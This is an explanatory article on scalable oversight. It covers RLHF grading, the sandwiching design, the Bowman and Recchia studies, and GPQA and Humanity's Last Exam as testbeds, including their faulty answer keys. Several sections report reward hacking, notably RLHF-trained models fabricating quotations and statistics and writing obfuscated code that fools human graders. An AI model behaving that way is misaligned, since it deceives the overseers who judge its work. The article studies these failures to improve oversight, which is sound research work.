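# Scalable Oversight Beyond Human Ability, and How Expert-Level Exams Are Used to Test It

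## Why people cannot simply grade a model that knows more than they do

Scalable oversight is supervision meant to stay reliable even when an AI system is more capable than its supervisor. It is needed because of how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. During training, a person or program judges the model's answers, and the training pushes the model toward answers that earn more approval. This works as long as the grader can tell good answers from bad ones, but it can fail, sometimes without anyone noticing, when the model knows more about the subject than the grader does.

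### How a language model learns from grades

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, and at that stage it can only continue a text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model after only this first training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush and then kept going, adding the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

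Training a language model to answer questions requires grading its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *The Polite Liar* (2025) divides into three stages. First, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Second, human raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The person or model that decides whether its answers are right is the overseer, or judge.

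The raters' preferences shape everything the policy learns in that last stage. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, and that the reward model therefore rewards confidence.

Developers can also have another model do the raters' job. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model grades answers against a written list of principles. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this can partly replace continuous human judgment. It saves a great deal of human time but doesn't establish whether the AI grader is right.

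Some tasks can be graded without human judgment. If a maths problem has a known numerical answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it, and if the task is to write code, a program can run the code on a set of tests. This works only if somebody already has the right answer or good tests.

Researchers measure and compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, draws mostly on practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Such a benchmark comes with an answer key supplied by experts. An experimenter can hide the key from an overseer until the end, then use it to count how often the overseer was fooled, but nobody has that check in everyday grading.

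### What the term means

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where it had a narrower sense than it has now. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designer would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after examining the result closely for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and these diverge from what the designer wanted. Scalable oversight meant getting safe behaviour out of rare thorough checks and frequent quick ones. The human in this example knows what a clean office is but doesn't have time to check often enough.

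*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. A supervisor might study such a system's answer for as long as she likes and still not know whether it is correct. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the problem of behaviour too complex for humans to evaluate.

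An overseer can fail because she lacks time, because she lacks knowledge, or because a wrong answer persuades her. One way to tell lack of time from lack of knowledge is to imagine giving her another week. A teacher checking a summary of a long novel would do much better, since she could read the novel. A teacher who doesn't know quantum chemistry would probably do no better at checking a claim in it, because a week is too short to learn the subject.

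Persuasion usually works only on a grader who also lacks knowledge or time. It is still a separate weakness because the errors it causes depend on the model being trained, so training can increase them. Errors that come from ignorance alone have little to do with who wrote the answer.

### When checking is easier than solving

For many tasks, checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it, which helps graders. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,633 is 89 times 97, though finding those two factors takes some work. A sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. In both cases, the answer contains the evidence needed to check it, and the checker can carry out any step that would reveal a mistake.

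A bare answer to an exam question comes with no evidence. If a model answers "C" to a question about drug interactions, a layperson can check it only by solving the question herself. An explanation helps only to the extent that she can judge its steps, and a false step in an unfamiliar subject looks much like a true one. It is also hard to check a claim that something is absent, such as that a program has no bugs, because a program can pass any number of tests and still have one. *AI Alignment* lists book summaries, complex code and weather forecasts among the hard cases. A forecast is easy to check only after the weather has happened, which is too late for anyone who needed to act on it.

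When people can't easily check a model's answers, they also lose a way to correct its training. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, points out that when people can read a record of what a model did and see whether it was bad, they have ground truth, and can keep fixing the training until the problem goes away. He thought at the time that people could still understand models' work by reviewing it directly, and needed help only with the volume.

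By 2026, most human checkers could no longer keep up with models in at least one field, AI development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes 75% or more of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and sees colleagues losing "the ability and the will" to own the research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield attribute this more to the volume of work than to its difficulty. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that he saw a reasonable chance that AI would be much better than people at almost everything within a year.

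### How approval can favour the worse policy

Suppose a policy earns 1 whenever the grader approves its answer and 0 otherwise. Write *p* for the share of its answers that are right, *t* for the share of right answers the grader approves, and *f* for the share of wrong answers the grader approves. The average reward is then

R = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Policy A is right 70% of the time. The grader approves 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones:

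R(A) = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.665 + 0.060 = 0.725

Policy B is right only 50% of the time, but it writes persuasively. The grader approves 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones:

R(B) = 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.475 + 0.400 = 0.875

Training on this reward moves the model towards B. A developer who tracks only the approval rate sees it rise from 72.5% to 87.5% and misses the 20-percentage-point drop in the share of right answers.

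Grading can misrank policies when a policy can raise its own *f*. In this example, B overtakes A once the grader approves more than half of B's wrong answers. If the grader caught B's wrong answers as often as A's, so that *f* were 20% for both, B would earn 0.575 and lose. As long as *t* and *f* are the same for every policy and *t* is larger, even a grader who makes many mistakes ranks policies by accuracy.

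The formula also shows where the pressure goes next. For policy A, one more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.0075 to the reward, and one more point of *f* adds 0.0030, so becoming right more often pays better. For policy B the figures are 0.0015 and 0.0050. Once a policy persuades well, being right earns it very little. (This says nothing about how hard either kind of improvement is to find, which in practice matters a lot.)

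Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the grading instead of doing the task better. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. Anyone who walks into the room can spot that trick, but Policy B's is harder to catch because it has already fooled the person who would have to spot it. The arithmetic is the same if the grader is an AI judge.

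### The experiment with human graders

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens to real people, using two tasks with answer keys. In the reading task, taken from the QuALITY benchmark, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, taken from the APPS benchmark, it wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

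The team trained small models, of about seven billion parameters, against three rewards meant to resemble human approval. For reading, they used one reward model built from people's judgments of arguments on this task and another built from general chat preferences. For programming, they observed that their graders wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

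Then people graded the models' output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Graders earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
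|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three rows. In the first, graders choosing between two options ended up doing worse than chance. Reduced effort does not explain these results, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

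The trained reading model made up statistics and quotations that graders found more convincing than those the earlier model made up. It also argued consistently for one side, while the earlier model sometimes argued for both. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so graders had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, its program passed all of the grader's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the grader's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

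For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the answer key. These models gave more correct answers, and the rate at which people approved wrong ones rose far less. So the persuasion came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

This is weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead than many people once thought, when they took it as proof. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code for the reading task cut each story off after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the text that remained. The reward model did not see the story at all. The policy therefore had almost no way to raise *p* in the formula, which left only *f* to raise.

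Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning, and the full story for both policy and reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet the reward hacking did not return, which suggests that the original effect depended on more than the missing text. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design and realistic for human evaluation, but the original paper doesn't mention the limit and presents the set-up as standard practice.

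The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and involved no human graders. The programming result looks the least damaged, since the code there cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues also do not dispute the general mechanism, which they say has already appeared in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, up 48% from before, and in a marketplace test the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements.

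The human numbers in the table are still real measurements. People did approve more wrong answers from those particular models, and the study shows that a reward can have this effect when the grader behind it has no access to the truth. It can't establish how strong the effect is in ordinary feedback training. It is also an imperfect example of a model that knows more than its overseer, because the reading policy mostly did not know the answer either. A more knowledgeable policy could answer correctly, but whether training leads it to do so depends on whether correct answers earn more reward than answers that only sound correct.

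## Placing a model between non-experts and experts

To test a method of oversight, an experimenter needs a model that knows more than its overseer and someone who can check afterwards whether the overseer was right. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to have both. Non-experts supervise a model on a task that it does better than most people but worse than specialists, and the specialists then check the result. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

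Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill needed to do it reliably or to supervise the model without help. The model has most of the knowledge and skill the task needs, but doesn't reliably use them when simply asked. The experts could supervise the task properly, but they only evaluate the outcome at the end. Until then, the non-experts aren't allowed to consult them or read anything they have written.

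Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Its training text contained more medical research than any clinician has read, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. Non-experts would have to get only sound advice from it without consulting doctors or medical books. For instance, they might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with consistent reasons. Doctors would then judge the advice.

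### Why the method must eventually work the first time

The design has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get reliable behaviour from the model, revising their approach until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use that comparison to improve the oversight method and start again. They stop when they can say whether any method of this kind is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures would do.

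The experts' verdicts help researchers develop a method, but the finished method has to work without them. Once a model outperforms the best specialists, no one can fill the expert's role, and overseers would discover a mistake only through its consequences. The aim is therefore a method that lets non-experts complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, on many kinds of task and with increasingly capable models.

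Reporting the best score from several methods can also overstate how good that method is. Suppose ten methods all produce right answers 75% of the time, and each is tested on its own random sample of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is about 4.3 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score about 82% on average through luck alone. Researchers can avoid this by testing the chosen method once more, on questions they didn't use to choose it.

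### An answer key in place of experts

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own experiment by letting non-experts only chat with a fixed model, whereas the full design would also let them retrain it or examine its inner workings. If people succeed under this restriction, the evidence is nearly as strong as it would be under the full design, since the answers they obtain could later serve as training data. Failure is weaker evidence, because the experiment doesn't test methods that rely on retraining.

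They also used an answer key instead of live experts. This makes exam questions convenient, because specialists do their part only once, however many overseers the experimenter tests. But a key can't show how well experts would have supervised the same model, and it covers only questions with one settled answer. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model has had some training on this task, but Bowman and colleagues expect oversight to matter most for work quite unlike a model's training.

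Later researchers have relaxed the design further. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied it to people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. Their system breaks the job into small choices, asks the user about them, and uses the answers to write the specification. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the writing, the specification met 55% of the requirements in a target document, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. In the main experiment, a language model played the user and another graded the results. Zhou and colleagues checked both against real people, but the simulated non-expert had the target document in its instructions, which most non-experts would not have.

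### What people achieved with an unreliable assistant

The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. One task used MMLU questions, which are hard for overseers mainly because many need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY questions about stories of some 5,000 words, where the main difficulty was a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story.

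Five people worked on each task, and the results cover four of the five. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, rating their confidence in each answer. They could question the assistant however they liked. They could also clear its memory of the conversation, which helped because the assistant tended to stand by its earlier mistakes.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
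|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In its best condition, the assistant reasoned step by step 20 times, and a reward model selected which reasoning to base the answer on. The weighted vote combines the four people's answers to a question and gives confident answers more weight. On both tasks, people using the assistant scored on average about ten points higher than the assistant did in its best condition.

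Participants found several ways to use the assistant better. One MMLU question asked for the legal name of a deed restriction that limited land to two-acre lots. The participant asked the assistant to define the terms in the answer options, cleared its memory, asked it the whole question, and correctly chose "negative covenant". Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and searched the story for them, which let them check part of what the assistant told them against the text in a way they couldn't on MMLU.

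The fifth person on each task scored far higher than the others without help, 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because they beat the assistant's best score. This fits the design, since someone who outperforms the model isn't a non-expert. Including them would have raised the averages for people alone to about 62.6% and 56.7%, still well below the assisted scores. But the researchers excluded them after seeing their results, which makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help. Screening participants on other questions before the experiment would have been better.

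Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which is a larger departure from the design. Bowman and colleagues showed them the answers so they could find out which strategies worked. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught them much about the subjects, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But it could have taught them, within the first few questions, how far to trust the assistant. They reported learning to rely on its facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Overseers without an answer key would have to work out how far to trust a model without this feedback, which may be the hardest part of their job.

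Help from the assistant also raised people's average confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Their confidence with help was fairly close to their accuracy. The votes' confidence was much less reliable. On MMLU, 84 of the 100 votes had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right, so they included about 16 of the 22 wrong votes.

The way the votes were combined probably contributed to this. The method multiplies the probabilities that the four people give to each option, then rescales the products to add up to one. If all four give the same option 60%, that option ends up at about 99%. This would be reasonable if the four had reached their views independently, but they had all been talking to the same assistant, which could mislead them all in the same way.

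### Oversight or pooled knowledge?

A person and a model can beat either one alone without any oversight taking place. Take someone who knows the answers to some MMLU questions, guesses among four options on the rest, and scores 57.2%. She must know about 43% of the answers. Now let her keep those and copy the assistant on everything else. If the assistant gets 57.2% of the remaining questions right, her score is

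0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

which is about what people with the assistant achieved, and she hasn't checked anything. The estimate is rough. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, which would lower the figure and leave some room for real checking. For QuALITY the same calculation gives 72%, a few points short of the actual 76.8%, so looking up quotations may have done some good there.

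Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a hint of this strategy in the original conversations, as they report in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second dataset from Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant, which could explain some of the gain. On QuALITY, they found no link between the number of messages and accuracy.

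The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Harder questions lead to longer conversations and to more mistakes, so accuracy could fall with the number of messages even if every message helped.

### Two tests on subjects that few people know

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies in which overseers knew little about the topics. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), and each had two possible answers.

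In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model. They had been told that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it got three of each person's four questions right. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

On their own, people were right 55% of the time. The conversation raised this to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. Those who read both arguments did slightly better overall than those who didn't (73% against 69%), but the planned tests found no significant advantage. They did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong, though that comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

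Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model got wrong when asked directly. They answered 72 of these correctly, fewer than the 96 or so expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 40 were real oversight, because people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Much of that oversight depended on the contradictions and would not have worked on a model that stuck to a consistent falsehood.

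In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and much more time. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 with an argument for it, a set-up known as open consultancy, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look into to help them check its answer.

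People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. The two groups spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total, and on average they did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answer. The list may not have been very good, as experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead to useful research. Another ten people did the same research without AI help and also averaged 73%, though two of them scored higher than all 106 of the others.

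### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Participants in the second study estimated how likely each answer was to be correct before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after their research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong. This happened even among the later recruits, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer.

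Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In automation bias, which is closely related, people assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

One of the Lojban questions shows how research could have this effect. The task was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two sentences that differed in a single word. The list of things to check included whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I", even though those words were the same in both sentences. Someone who looks them up and finds that GPT-4 translated them correctly has learned nothing about which sentence is better, but may well trust GPT-4's answer more.

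Bias is one possible explanation, but a question that misleads GPT-4 may also mislead a person with a search engine, whatever that person believed beforehand. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need many people to research the same questions without seeing an answer first, and the group of ten is small for that.

Research on fact-checking gives better evidence that how an answer is displayed matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini, and showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. People who saw its verdict and reasoning did better than unaided people when the verdict was right, but worse when it was wrong.

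People who saw only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when its verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When its verdict was wrong, they did about as well as unaided people (64.0% versus 61.5%). So it seems better to show overseers the evidence without the verdict. But in a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

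*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness across a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer among three raters. Without help, raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When they could choose from up to three answers written by Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%. With Gemini, which split tasks into parts and filled in many of them, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

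This barely showed in overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks, because people with help also agreed with the models more often when the models were right. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the results don't establish that the help caused the drop. On two of the datasets, the models used for comparison could also search the web, while the models helping the raters could not.

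### What a test of oversight has to measure

An overseer affects accuracy in two ways: she corrects some of the model's wrong answers, and she overrules some of its right ones. Write *a* for the share of questions the model gets right, *c* for the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, and *s* for the share of its right answers that she spoils. Her accuracy is

A = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

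and she does better than copying the model only if (1 − a) × c is larger than a × s. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, *a* was 0.75. People corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers, which added about 9 points, and spoiled about 18% of the right ones, which cost 13. That is how they ended up at 71%.

As models improve, it becomes harder for an overseer to correct more answers than she spoils. If a model is right 95% of the time, an overseer who corrects 37.5% of its errors adds less than 2 percentage points to its accuracy, and overruling 2% of its right answers cancels that gain. An experiment should therefore report corrected errors and overruled right answers separately, because a change in overall accuracy could come from either.

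Correcting a model isn't necessarily oversight, since the person may have already known the answer. Experimenters can check this by recording people's answers and confidence before showing them anything from the model. The corrections that matter most are on questions where the person was only guessing, so this works best with people who score close to chance on their own. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study were close to chance, at 55% on two-option questions, but Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 57.2% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%.

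People also need some practice at questioning a model. Bowman and colleagues planned to have them practice on a different task in future, so that the answers to the real questions could stay hidden until the end. People can add less knowledge as models learn more, so Recchia and colleagues want researchers to check whether a method still works with stronger models and harder problems.

The models in these experiments were not trained to mislead their questioners, so their mistakes were probably easier to catch than deliberate deception would be. In debate, one model may have to argue for a wrong answer, which makes the overseer's task harder. Bowman and colleagues consider debate a good fit for sandwiching for that reason. With any method, experimenters need questions that non-experts can't answer and that the model still sometimes gets wrong, and such questions become rarer with each new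 generation of models.

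## Choosing an expert-level exam and keeping it hard enough

MMLU is too easy for most oversight experiments, since non-experts can answer many of its questions without help. Two newer exams, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, are better suited to these experiments. Their makers chose the questions in very different ways, which affects which experiments each exam is good for.

### What the questions have to offer

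Experts have to agree on the exam's answers. If two specialists disagree about the answer to a question, an experimenter can't tell whether an overseer who sided with one of them was fooled.

The exam questions have to be too hard for non-experts to answer even with web search. Otherwise, an overseer's correct answer may come from looking it up rather than from the oversight method. The model has to be accurate enough to be useful to the overseer while still making enough mistakes to test whether the overseer can catch them.

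The wrong options also need to be plausible enough to argue for. In many experiments a model has to defend a wrong answer, and if that answer is silly, the overseer will reject it without help from the oversight method being tested. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made two-option questions from GPQA and other exams by keeping the right answer and picking one of the wrong ones at random. This is simple and unbiased, but some of the wrong answers picked will be easy to dismiss. Keeping the wrong option that most non-experts chose would make the test harder.

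Going from four options to two also raises the score a person can get by guessing. Suppose non-experts either know an answer or guess, and score 34% on four-option questions. They must know about 12% of the answers, because 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. With two options, they would score 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5, or 56%. Experimenters should therefore measure overseers' unaided scores on the two-option version rather than reuse scores from the original exam.

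Finally, the questions and answers should not have leaked into the models' training data.

### How GPQA's makers tested questions on people

David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023. The exam consists of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question with an explanation of the answer, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question before a third specialist tried it.

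Next, three skilled non-experts tried to answer the question with web access. According to From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, they were PhD candidates in other fields, paid to get the answers right. They spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question. The exam cost about $120,000 to make, mostly for people's time.

Across all the questions collected, the specialists who checked them chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes the specialists recognized afterwards. The non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

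The main version has 448 questions, but most researchers report scores on a subset of 198 called GPQA Diamond. The makers included a question in Diamond only if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both specialists got it right, or one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. Many pages quote the 65% and 34% as scores on Diamond, although those figures are for the larger collection. LabIndex, a website that collects facts about benchmarks, gives 81.3% as the specialists' score on Diamond.

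That figure is also a biased measure of specialists' accuracy, because the makers picked the questions using the same people's answers. The effect is easier to see with the non-experts. If all three guessed at random among the four options, and the makers kept a question only when at most one of them was right, the three would average about 17% on the remaining questions. A new group of guessers would average 25% on the same questions. An experimenter who wants to know how non-experts do on Diamond therefore has to test new non-experts.

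Kenton and colleagues used GPQA in two forms, which shows how much an experimenter can do with one exam. In one form, the stronger model saw a text explaining the answer and the judge did not, which creates an information gap. In the other, nobody had a text, so any difference came from ability. They drew 128 questions for each form. (Debate helped more in experiments with an information gap than in those without.)

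### How Humanity's Last Exam selected against models

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted questions that the best models could not answer. They collected them from nearly a thousand specialists around the world and offered a $500,000 prize pool for the best ones. Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation, and the submission system immediately tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

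Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on these questions and helped the contributors improve them. In another round, the organisers and a group of reviewers chose which questions to accept. Reviewers did not have to check the full explanation of an answer if this would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

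The public exam has 2,500 questions, mostly in mathematics and the sciences, with some in the humanities and other subjects. About 24% are multiple choice, with five or more options, and the rest ask for a short answer that a grader can check against the answer key. Around 14% include an image. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check whether models' scores on the published ones are inflated.

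Most HLE questions need new wrong answers before they can be used in a two-option experiment. A model's own mistakes are an obvious source because they tend to be plausible. But if the answer key is wrong, the "mistake" may be the right answer, and the experimenter will then ask one model to defend a correct answer that is labeled wrong.

### Why it matters who fails the questions

A question can be hard for models but easy for non-experts. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test in which the research group's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, while people seem to manage the task in well under half an hour. Such questions are of little use for testing oversight, since almost anyone could check the answers.

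The most useful questions for oversight are those that a model gets right and a skilled outsider gets wrong, but HLE's filter removed them. When the exam came out, models scored below 10%, so an overseer had little to gain from asking them. GPQA filtered its questions by testing them on people, so it kept those that outsiders got wrong even if models could already answer them.

A filter based on models also goes out of date quickly. It selects questions that were hard for GPT-4o, and many of them may be easy for a model released two years later. People without chemistry training are still about as bad at chemistry as they were in 2023, but search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results, so anyone repeating GPQA's test with new participants must decide whether to let them read it.

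By 2026, models had improved enough to make HLE more useful for testing oversight than it was at first. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) lists a score of 46.9% without tools for Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April. Newer models probably score higher. A model with a score near 50% can answer many questions that a layperson can't, but it still makes many mistakes. Unlike GPQA's makers, HLE's makers did not test their questions on outsiders, so an experimenter still has to show that the intended overseers fail them.

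### Wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong and a model answers correctly, the filter counts the answer as a failure and keeps the question. It therefore keeps almost every question with a wrong key but removes most sound ones.

This effect could be strong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong answer key and all of them got through. They would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to the reviewers, who would have had to find these errors, often in subjects where checking an answer takes far longer than five minutes. This is only a rough illustration, since many attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

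FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam in 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the company used one of its own agents and independent specialists to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one read the question. FutureHouse more exactly estimated the contradicted share at 29% and released a smaller set of vetted questions, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also reported.

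One of the disputed questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only ever made a handful of oganesson atoms, that it is probably a solid, and that researchers who tabulate the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that knows a lot of chemistry may still get a question like this wrong because it is a trick.

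Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public exam. A new review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found disagreement on about 18%, which they consider normal for exams at this level. The figure rose to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's, when they counted every question that even one reviewer disputed. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they can keep revising.

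So part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how many people have to object before a question counts as faulty. The difference matters less for an oversight experiment than for the exam's reputation. Even if only 15% of questions were faulty, an overseer would often lose points for correct answers, and a question that specialists disagree about is unsuitable whichever of them is right.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several models attempted it eight times, and a group of internal experts made the decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the questions that looked fixable, which produced 1,143 corrected ones, and the remaining 689 are still uncertain. Researchers who want the cleanest keys use the 668, known as HLE-Gold. (FutureHouse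 gave its own vetted set a similar name, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.)

The errors lowered models' scores considerably. The table below excludes questions with images, and its right-hand column covers only questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed.

| Model | All questions, before and after correction | Corrected questions only, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4%, 48.2% | 19.0%, 48.9% |
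| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0%, 46.8% | 20.0%, 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4%, 43.3% | 14.4%, 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9%, 36.4% | 7.9%, 47.5% |

The errors also distorted comparisons between models. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by about seven points before the corrections and about five afterwards. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 scored higher.

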